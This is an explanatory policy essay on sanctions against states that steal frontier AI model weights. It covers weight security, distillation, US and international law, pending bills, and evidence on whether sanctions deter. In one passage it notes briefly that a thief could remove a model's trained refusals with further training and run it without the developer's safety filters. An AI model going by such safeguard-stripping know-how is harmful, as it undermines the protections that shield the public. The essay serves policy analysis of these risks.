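# Sanctions against states that acquire or use stolen frontier AI models

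## Stolen model weights, states outside an agreement, and kinds of sanction

Sanctions are restrictions that governments place on dealings with another state, or with its companies and citizens, to change its conduct or limit what it can do. They can freeze its money abroad, cut off its supply of some technology, or close markets to its exports. Governments have used them against nuclear programmes, invasions and hacking. Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence also rely on them, because an agreement among some states leaves others outside it. A state outside the agreement could steal an advanced AI model instead of building one.

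Views on what sanctions could do about the theft of model weights fall roughly into three groups. The most hopeful is that a credible threat of economic loss would deter a state from stealing them. The second relies less on the threat and more on restricting computer chips, since a state without chips can do little with stolen weights. Sceptics expect sanctions neither to prevent the theft nor to limit the use of the weights, because the likely thieves are either already poor and isolated or too important to punish, and the theft may never be proved.

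### What a thief takes and what stays behind

A current AI model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a long computation called training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND described how developers might protect weights, especially those of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

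ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news article, puts developers' spending on their models in the billions of dollars, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection would carry two terabytes in about four and a half hours. A thief needs money and time to get into the network and move that much data out unnoticed.

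The thief then has a working model and, as ynet points out, can run it without the developer's oversight and without some of the developer's safety mechanisms. The filters that screen users' requests and the staff who close suspicious accounts stay with the company. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can weaken it with a little further training.

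Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the chips, the engineers or the training data, and it gives only part of the know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, from design knowledge, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but not how to build the next model, and the next model comes quickly. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

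While developers race to train better models, a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. If an agreement stopped further training, the stolen copy would stay level with the best models anyone else had for as long as the agreement held, so a successful agreement would make theft more rewarding than it is today.

Theft also differs from two other ways to obtain a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to another developer's model through its public interface, records the answers, and trains its own model on them. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface, and that Google has documented similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic has accused another Chinese company,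 MiniMax, of the same practice, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The distiller never obtains the original weights. Its new model has some of the original's abilities, and it must own or rent the chips to train that model.

The other way, which involves no theft, is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Open-weight models also limit the value of theft, since a state that steals a closed model gains only its advantage in capability over the best model the state could have downloaded.

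### How well developers guard their weights

Most discussions of this subject use a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers counted 38 distinct routes an attacker might take to reach a set of weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They also estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each route, and from this they built five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, level 3 cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 the routine operations of capable states. At level 5, a developer could withstand a state that had made it a priority target, as described in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

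On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3. In a dispatch published by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

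Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This objection affects the exact grade more than the main point. Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report had already described state attackers with novel attack methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. An independent essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the industry at roughly level 3.

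Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays Rosen's list of better protections, which includes cutting systems off from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers, and less access for employees. All of these measures slow down the people who build models, which helps to explain why the security gap persists.

The known incidents are suggestive but do not establish whether a state has already acquired or used a stolen frontier model. Early in 2023 a hacker stole design details from OpenAI's internal messaging system but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced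 its limited release, but using a model is different from stealing its weights.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, judged in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights, as War on the Rocks reported. This is expert suspicion, not confirmation. But the absence of a public copy is little evidence that no theft has occurred. Gladstone's founders told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at one laboratory who was not worried because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. They were baffled, reasonably, because a state that had stolen a model for its intelligence service would have no reason to enter it in a public ranking.

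### The problem of outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an agreement to halt advanced AI, but its rules would not fully cover a stolen model. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would not restrict smaller ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

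The two limits work together because a hidden cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to train a forbidden model in any useful time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about five years to reach the banned scale, or half that at lower precision.

This design fails against a stolen model, because the model has already been trained, perhaps lawfully and before the agreement began. The thief only has to run the weights, which takes far fewer chips than training them, and any retraining to remove the model's refusals would normally stay well below the thresholds. Limits on training and chips can still catch a distiller, who has to train a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft targets training, and that controls on running models would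 be "more invasive". They propose stopping training before anyone has produced a model that is dangerous merely to run. If governments acted later, the weights of such models would already be in members' data centres, guarded at whatever level of security the developers had reached.

Some models above the threshold cannot be recalled because their developers have already released the weights. These include DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. A state outside the agreement could keep running them without having stolen anything, so sanctions for theft would concern the stronger models that developers had kept closed.

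The draft agreement would not bind non-members, but members would deny them AI chips and the means of making chips, and could use economic sanctions against a state that refuses to join. Scher and colleagues model parts of their text on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and that North Korea signed it, left and also built them.

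No such agreement is in force, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues themselves saw no political will for one. Governments could still punish the theft of a model under their own laws, but a coalition defending a common limit against an outsider remains hypothetical.

### Kinds of sanction and what they are for

An invented case helps to distinguish the possibilities. Tarvia is a poor, isolated state that earns most of its foreign currency by selling coal to two neighbours. It has joined no agreement on AI. It cannot make advanced chips but has bought a modest number through middlemen. Its hackers spend a year inside the network of a company in a member state and steal a frontier model with one trillion parameters (weights). Tarvia's army wants the model for hacking and weapons research.

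The members could begin with financial sanctions, freezing the assets Tarvia's central bank holds abroad and forbidding their own banks to handle its payments. Technology sanctions would stop the supply of chips, chipmaking tools and software. They would also need to cover cloud computing, or Tarvia could upload the stolen weights to rented machines in another country. Trade sanctions would target Tarvia's coal.

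All of these bind only people and companies under the members' authority, so they do not reach Tarvia's coal buyers. Secondary sanctions are meant to reach them by penalising third parties for dealing with the target. For example, a bank in a neighbouring country that pays for Tarvian coal risks losing its access to the members' financial system. In sanctions relief, governments lift or suspend measures in return for agreed conduct.

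The same measure can serve quite different purposes, and arguments about whether sanctions "work" often go wrong here. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a cost if somebody commits it. For Tarvia it has to succeed before the hackers copy the file. Suppose that Tarvia expects a gain G from the model and an extra loss L from new sanctions, that the chance of the members tracing the theft to it is a, and that the chance of their then imposing the sanctions is s. On a simple calculation of expected value the threat deters only if

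a × s × L > G.

If both chances are one half, the loss, L, must be more than four times the gain. L includes only what Tarvia would lose because of the theft. It is small for a state that already sells little abroad, and zero for a state that expects the same sanctions however it behaves.

Compellence uses pressure to make a target stop or undo something it is already doing. After the theft, the members would use it to demand that Tarvia shut the model down and delete every copy. This is usually harder than deterrence. Tarvia would have to publicly give up something it already has, and believe that the members would then lift the sanctions. The members would have to believe that Tarvia had deleted every copy, even though a drive holding another one would be easy to hide.

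Denial prevents an act, or limits its benefit, by withholding what the act requires. A developer that reached RAND's level 5 would be practising denial before a theft, and a chip embargo is denial afterwards. The success of denial depends heavily on how chip sellers, smugglers and cloud companies behave, and very little on Tarvia's fears and calculations.

After a chip embargo, Tarvia might still have its stolen model but only enough computing power for fifty army hackers instead of the five thousand it had planned. The embargo would have failed as deterrence and compellence but largely succeeded as denial, unless fifty hackers were enough for the army's purposes.

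## The laws that allow such sanctions and how they have been used

If the company Tarvia stole from were American, the US government could punish some of those involved under existing laws. Congress and several presidents wrote these laws for trade secrets, hacking and exports in general, and none of them mentions model weights. The government applies them by listing particular people, companies or agencies. To freeze the assets of a whole state, the President would most likely issue a new order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze foreign property and forbid dealings with it.

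### American laws already in force

The closest fit for stolen weights is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law on January 5, 2023. *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, lists two conditions for sanctions under the act. The President must find that a foreign person or company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets from Americans. The theft must also have contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or economic health, or be reasonably likely to cause one.

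A trade secret is, roughly, valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so the weights of a closed model should qualify, but published weights would not. PAIPA applies only when the victim is American, so it does not help a developer in Britain or China.

PAIPA lets the President list the thieves, anyone who gave them significant money, material or technology, any company the thieves own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The words "benefited from" matter most for AI, because a laboratory that knowingly accepted a stolen model from its country's intelligence service could face sanctions even if none of its staff had hacked anything.

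Once the President has made the finding, the President must impose sanctions but has some choice over how severe they are. An individual loses access to property under US control and the right to a visa. For a company, the President must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. Some are severe, such as freezing its property or forbidding banking and foreign-exchange transactions. Others, such as denying it American government contracts or help from the US Export-Import Bank, would have little effect on a foreign army's hacking unit, which needs neither.

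Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued under IEEPA in 2015 and later presidents have amended, allows but does not require sanctions for harmful cyber activity from abroad. The Treasury Department imposes them by listing the target, which freezes all of the target's property within US jurisdiction and generally forbids Americans to deal with the target, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The freeze extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least half.

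State agencies can also be sanctioned. In December 2016, Obama used an amended version of the order against two Russian intelligence services, the GRU and the FSB, over interference in that year's election. The original order covered theft of trade secrets only if it was for commercial advantage or private gain, a condition that PAIPA does not have. That condition fits a company copying a rival's product better than an army seeking a weapon.

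The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts an organisation's access to American goods, software and technology, but doesn't freeze its money or stop it from using its banks. Suppliers need a licence to send these items to a listed organisation, and the government often refuses to grant one. A committee drawn from several departments decides by majority vote whether to list an organisation. It needs only reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

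Commerce can add a company to the Entity List without waiting for a court ruling. In October 2018 it listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the American company Micron had accused of using its stolen designs. Commerce cited the danger to American suppliers of chips for military systems. Jinhua depended on American chipmaking tools and the engineers who serviced them, and its plans for mass production stalled within months. In 2024 a federal judge acquitted the company of the theft. The Entity List is attractive to a government that wants to act quickly, but that speed also makes mistakes more likely.

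European governments have narrower tools. The European Union has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks since 2019, and Britain set up its own in 2020 after leaving the EU. Both allow governments to freeze the assets of those responsible and bar them from entry. The EU judges how serious an attack is by factors including the economic loss and the amount or nature of the data stolen, so a theft of weights could qualify. All member governments must agree to each listing. The EU's first listings, in July 2020, named six people and three organisations, including a unit of Russian military intelligence and a North Korean company.

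### The first two uses of PAIPA

The State Department first used PAIPA on February 24, 2026, more than three years after it became law, in a case involving stolen hacking tools. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight components of tools that his employer supplied only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a brokerage in St Petersburg that advertises openly and whose customers include the Russian government. A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

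The State Department sanctioned the buyers: Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. It imposed five penalties on the two companies, the legal minimum. It froze their property, banned American investment in them, and prohibited US bank loans above $10 million, banking transactions and foreign-exchange transactions. On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned all three, along with four other people and companies, under Executive Order 13694.

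According to King & Spalding, the State Department thought that Zelenyuk had set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier US sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Those sanctions had therefore made business harder for him but had not stopped it. The new sanctions also came after the sale, and freezing a broker's assets does not retrieve files that have already been sold. Baker McKenzie says the Treasury alleged that Operation Zero had already resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

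This precedent is useful for stolen models because the government punished a buyer. A criminal group that stole weights would need a customer with enough chips to run them, and that customer would now know it could face sanctions.

The second case is closer to AI. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to a personal account. According to trial evidence reported by China Money Network (2026), he was negotiating during this period to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

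Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The difference between the two offences matters for sanctions on states because theft of trade secrets can be purely private, whereas economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026, carried by ABC News).

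PAIPA requires no proof that a government was involved, and on October 19, 2026, the State Department used it against five Chinese entities. One was Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The others were the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake; two of MiraclePlus's venture capital funds; and a wholly owned subsidiary of one of the funds. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a theft on or after January 5, 2023, the day PAIPA became law. Ding had begun copying the files eight months before the law was enacted.

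These penalties were milder than those on Operation Zero. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. PAIPA requires at least four further penalties for each entity, but the government did not choose to freeze their property. The Treasury put all five on a list reserved for sanctions without such a freeze, which it calls "non-blocking". China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures" in response.

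Losing American investors may hurt venture capital funds, but it would make no difference to an intelligence service. Ding had also taken designs for the computing systems on which Google runs AI, not the weights of a model. Neither case is therefore a close precedent for sanctioning a state that steals a frontier model. The Ding case does show that the government will punish investors in a company built on stolen AI technology, though it took 31 months from his arrest to do so.

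### Two bills on extracting models

Both main proposals in Congress concern distillation. PAIPA is poorly suited to distillation because the distiller trains on answers that the company sends to its users, which the company would struggle to call secret. On April 15, 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Eight days later, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

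H.R. 8283 would probably not cover a thief who broke into a company and copied a model's weights. Its preamble lists weights among the things that foreigners might acquire, but its operative definition is narrower. A "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", where "such querying" evades access controls, relies on fraudulent accounts or breaks the owner's terms of service. The signs from which officials may infer an attacker's purpose also concern querying, namely its volume, pattern and timing.

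"Querying" means using a model, which does not describe breaking into a server. A lawyer could argue that "extracting" is broader and should govern. The phrase "another AI model" would still be a problem, because someone who only runs a stolen copy has not trained or improved another model, and has replicated one only in a loose sense.

The bill would punish foreign individuals and companies. It would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts that help them. Officials would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the President could freeze the property of those identified. A committee would also vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the first assessment was complete, so past offenders would not face export restrictions under this process for earlier attacks.

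The bill's assessment must name any agency of a government "of concern" that gave the attackers material help. China and Russia are in this category from the start, and officials could add others from a group of countries under US arms embargoes, such as North Korea and Iran. The bill sets no penalty for the state, or for an agency that only gave such help.

On August 5, 2026, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Its text is mostly the same as the House bill's, with two important changes. One replaces "querying" with "extraction", which makes it easier to argue that the bill covers breaking in and copying the weights. The problem with the phrase "another AI model" remains. The sponsors also had distillation in mind when they described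 their bill. Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) refers to Chinese entities distilling American models and does not mention stolen weights.

The BLADE Act would also make sanctions mandatory instead of optional. The government would have to put the attackers on the Entity List and freeze their property, unless the President certified to Congress in writing that a waiver was in the national interest.

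Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the Senate bill appeared, defends optional sanctions. It argues that the President gains leverage from being able to delay sanctions, tie them to a laboratory's conduct or trade them away in talks, and that a compulsory trigger removes all three options. This is a good argument about compellence, where there is something to bargain over, but deterrence depends more on the chance that sanctions follow at all (s in the calculation for Tarvia). An optional power lets a potential thief hope that the President will have other priorities. The BLADE Act's waiver is a reasonable compromise because the President could still withhold sanctions but would have to explain the decision to Congress.

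The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the House bill in principle but wants four changes. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado first objects that the definition relies too much on terms of service, private contracts that companies can change whenever they like and that often forbid harmless conduct. Maldonado would limit sanctions to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

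The second objection is that officials would probably compile the public list of attackers from what AI companies told them, perhaps supported by classified intelligence, so an organisation named by mistake would see little evidence it could dispute. Maldonado would require a public summary of the evidence for every name. The remaining two requests are explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, and an explanation of how the government's own methods of building AI would comply with the standards it sets for others.

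Of the four, the demand for evidence applies most directly to stolen weights. Distillation leaves the victim with records of the accounts used and the questions asked, but a competent thief may leave very little evidence. Much of what officials know might also come from sources they cannot reveal, which would make a public summary hard to write. But sanctions on a state would also need the support of other governments, which would ask for the same evidence.

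Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 8283 and approved it 43 to 0 on April 22, according to The Lobby's bill tracker (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The BLADE Act went to the Senate Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and the official record on GovInfo lists no later action (*Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026).

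Huizenga also tried a quicker route, which was to attach H.R. 8283 to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Members often add other measures to that bill, and Huizenga submitted his in June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). This version moved the lead role from the State Department to Commerce and kept the word "querying". It seems not to have reached the floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments that the House took up, and the only one under Huizenga's name concerns missile technology.

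The House did adopt two amendments on AI security. One orders an assessment of the risk that foreign states will spy on AI data centres, and the other calls for voluntary guidance to the Pentagon's AI contractors on insider threats. In October the two chambers were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The text was still in dispute on November 12, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a disagreement over one measure. Negotiators can add a measure that neither chamber has voted on, so this route may still be available.

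### What international law permits

National laws set out whom officials may punish at home, but whether a coalition may lawfully punish a state that never joined its agreement depends on international law. The coalition starts with a disadvantage because, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If an AI agreement forbids its members to run models above some limit, a non-member such as Tarvia does not breach it by running one. A treaty rule can eventually become customary law that binds non-members if nearly all states follow it and regard it as law, but that usually takes many years, and a state that objects from the start can remain exempt.

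The theft itself does not clearly violate international law either. Almost every state makes spying a crime at home but spies abroad, and no general treaty forbids it in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law and cyber operations, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the way a state carries it out may. Governments disagree about when it does. France says an unauthorised intrusion into its systems may breach its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions in cyberspace.

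In 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that no state should steal trade secrets by computer to give its companies a competitive advantage. This is the closest states have come to banning the theft of technology, but it is a political promise and not legally binding. It also does not cover theft for military purposes, so Tarvia, which wants the model for its army, would not have broken it even as a member of the G20.

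None of this prevents sanctions, because many are lawful whether or not the target has broken any rule. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Examples include expelling diplomats, ending aid and refusing to sell something that no treaty obliges a state to sell. An embargo on chips for Tarvia would normally be retorsion, as would a rule forbidding a member's own banks to handle Tarvian payments.

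In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American economic pressure on Nicaragua, which included a trade embargo and an end to aid. The court did not regard these measures as breaching the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but it found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Members of an AI coalition would therefore have to check their own trade and investment treaties with the target before they acted.

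When a measure would break such a treaty or some other obligation, the coalition needs a stronger justification. One is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law excuses because the target broke the law first. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply. Its response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and end when the breach ends. It must also aim to make the other state meet its obligations, so a government cannot use a countermeasure purely to punish that state or warn others.

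These conditions fit the theft of model weights poorly. If the spying was lawful, there is no breach to justify countermeasures. If it was unlawful, the state where the robbed company is based is clearly the injured one, but lawyers disagree about whether its allies may take countermeasures too. A cautious coalition would want to show a breach before freezing Tarvia's central-bank reserves, because the legality of such a freeze is uncertain. International law gives these assets broad immunity from foreign courts, and it is unclear how far that immunity also limits a freeze by government order. The coalition would not need to show a breach to impose the chip embargo.

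Trade rules are a smaller obstacle to such sanctions than they seem. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban exports to one another or treat one member worse than the rest. But an exception allows a member to take action that it considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and it accepted Russia's claim of one in a dispute with Ukraine. In 2022 another panel rejected an American claim that such an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

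A coalition that cut off chips after a single theft could therefore lose a case at the WTO, but the ruling might have little effect. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government can block an adverse ruling by appealing it. China has the right to bring a complaint because it is a WTO member, while North Korea and Iran are not members and cannot.

Even if every measure were lawful, a coalition's agreement could bind only its members. It could oblige them to impose sanctions on outsiders, and each member would then need national laws like the American ones to carry them out. Countries that buy Tarvia's coal could keep buying it if they had not joined. Only the UN Security Council can oblige all UN members to take part. Under the UN Charter, it may declare a threat to peace and order them to cut economic ties with the state responsible, and this duty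 overrides their other treaties.

Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of the five could block an order against itself or a friendly state, and even a coalition led by the United States and China would need Russia not to veto. Once passed, an order still depends on states to enforce it. Russia's veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korean sanctions in 2024, and when UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

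## The case that the threat of sanctions can deter theft

Governments that hope to deter theft need a possible thief to expect to lose more than it gains by stealing a model. They do not need the Security Council for this. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that endorsed H.R. 8283 in June 2026, claims that the bill's penalties would make extraction attacks "cost more than they yield". When the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty announced the BLADE Act, Senator Andy Kim, one of its Democratic sponsors, called such powers critical "to deter direct attacks on U.S. AI models". Hagerty promised to "expose and punish" the attackers.

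This argument was made about distillation, but it applies to stolen weights too. Its supporters could fairly add that the threat only has to deter the company that would run the stolen model, not the whole state. A spy agency that steals a frontier model to help its country's economy has to give it to a company with enough chips to serve many customers. If that company sells abroad or borrows from foreign banks, its managers have good reason to refuse the model, which leaves the agency with less to gain from stealing it.

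### How large the threat must be

The calculation for Tarvia multiplied the chance of tracing the theft by the chance that sanctions would follow. Call the result p, the chance of being caught and punished. The threat deters if

p × L > G,

where L is still the added loss from sanctions. G is now a net gain, meaning the value of the stolen model minus the cost of stealing it and the value of the best model the state could have had anyway.

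Suppose a government expects a net gain of $2 billion and puts its chance of being caught and punished at 40%. The sanctions must then cost it more than $5 billion, because 40% of $5 billion is $2 billion. If they would cost $6 billion, the expected loss is $2.4 billion and the theft is a bad bet. If the chance of punishment falls to 10%, the necessary loss rises to $20 billion. Better detection and a reputation for following through can therefore do as much as harsher penalties. (No government puts a dollar figure on a weapon it thinks it needs to survive, so the sum fits commercial theft better than military theft.)

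Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, adds a condition that is easy to overlook. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller writes that a government must also believe it can avoid the sanctions by behaving well. Let q be the chance that it will suffer the same sanctions even if it steals nothing. The condition becomes

(p − q) × L > G.

If q is 15%, the theft adds only 25 percentage points to the risk of sanctions, and the loss needed to deter it rises from $5 billion to $8 billion.

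Miller thinks the United States has damaged its credibility on sanctions. Iraq dismantled its programmes for weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. A coalition that wants to deter model theft would have to keep some sanctions in reserve rather than use them in unrelated disputes.

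### Why successful threats are hard to count

The best-known survey of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, found that 34% of those used between 1900 and 1990 succeeded, and a critic, Robert Pape, cut the figure to 5%. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that such counts miss many successes. A target that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has every reason to do so before they start, so the governments that end up under sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones.

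Counting only the sanctions that were imposed could greatly understate how well the policy works. In a hypothetical case, twenty governments consider stealing a model, and the threat of sanctions stops twelve of them. The other eight steal one, the coalition imposes sanctions on all eight, and two back down. A historian who counts only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25% (two of eight), although the policy worked on 70% of the governments (fourteen of twenty).

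However, the historian cannot tell why the twelve did nothing. They may have feared sanctions, or they may never have wanted the model. The selection argument is a good reason to distrust the low success rates, but the true rate cannot be worked out from it, and a careless advocate could use it to count every theft that never happened as a success.

Drezner therefore looked for disputes in which the threats were on record. American trade, labour and environmental laws require officials to threaten sanctions through a formal procedure, so the threat is documented even if the target gives in at once. Earlier researchers had collected 195 of these episodes, mostly from the mid-1970s to the 1990s, and judged whether the target made significant concessions.

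| Purpose | Cases that ended with a threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening foreign markets | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The pattern matches Drezner's prediction, though the trade figures alone are not statistically significant at the conventional level. Many of the environmental successes that came after the United States imposed sanctions came within days, apparently once the target saw that the Americans were not bluffing.

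None of the 195 cases concerned security. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make sanctions fail more often overall, but that the successes would still come mainly at the threat stage. In early 2001, for example, an American threat to withdraw aid pushed Yugoslavia's new government into arresting its former president, Slobodan Milosevic. The reply is reasonable, but deterring theft depends on the overall rate of success, and a country cares more about a weapon than about its rules on fishing nets. Drezner's earlier theory also predicts that governments concede less to rivals they expect to quarrel with again, because giving way now weakens them in the next dispute.

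*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) is a larger dataset that also covers security disputes. Almost half of its 1,412 cases from around the world are trade disputes. Governments threatened sanctions without imposing them in 567 cases and imposed them in 845. The target gave in at least partly in 27% of all cases, and the success rate rises to 41% if negotiated settlements also count. Both figures count cases with no known outcome as failures. Excluding those cases raises the figures to 37.5% and 56%.

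If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage. Threats succeeded in about 46% of the cases that ended with a threat, compared with 37% of the cases in which governments imposed sanctions. Threats still had the higher success rate, but by a much smaller margin than in Drezner's sample, and more than half of the successes came after sanctions had begun.

Neither dataset quite measures deterrence. A law that promised sanctions against anyone who stole model weights would be a standing threat to every state. Morgan and colleagues exclude such threats until somebody breaks the law, because the United States has standing threats against every state that might sponsor terrorists or explode a nuclear device, and including them all would, they say, "vastly overstate" how well threats work. The remaining cases are mostly demands that a particular government change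 something it is already doing, which is closer to compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, so these rates may understate what a standing threat could do, but they cannot show that it would work.

The data are more useful on what makes a threat effective. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested every combination of eighteen explanations proposed by other scholars, 262,143 statistical models in all, on an earlier version of the dataset. A high cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were consistently associated with success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. The condition for deterrence predicts the first of these results. The later dataset has a similar pattern, with success in 51% of cases where several governments acted together and 31% where one acted alone. If its members kept their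 word, an AI coalition with its own institution would have both advantages.

If targets look ahead and calculate, threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the threatening government little, or when it cares a great deal about the issue, because it is then more likely to follow through. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021), by two of the people who built the dataset, tested these and related predictions and found no support for them. The results suggest that the two sides pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires.

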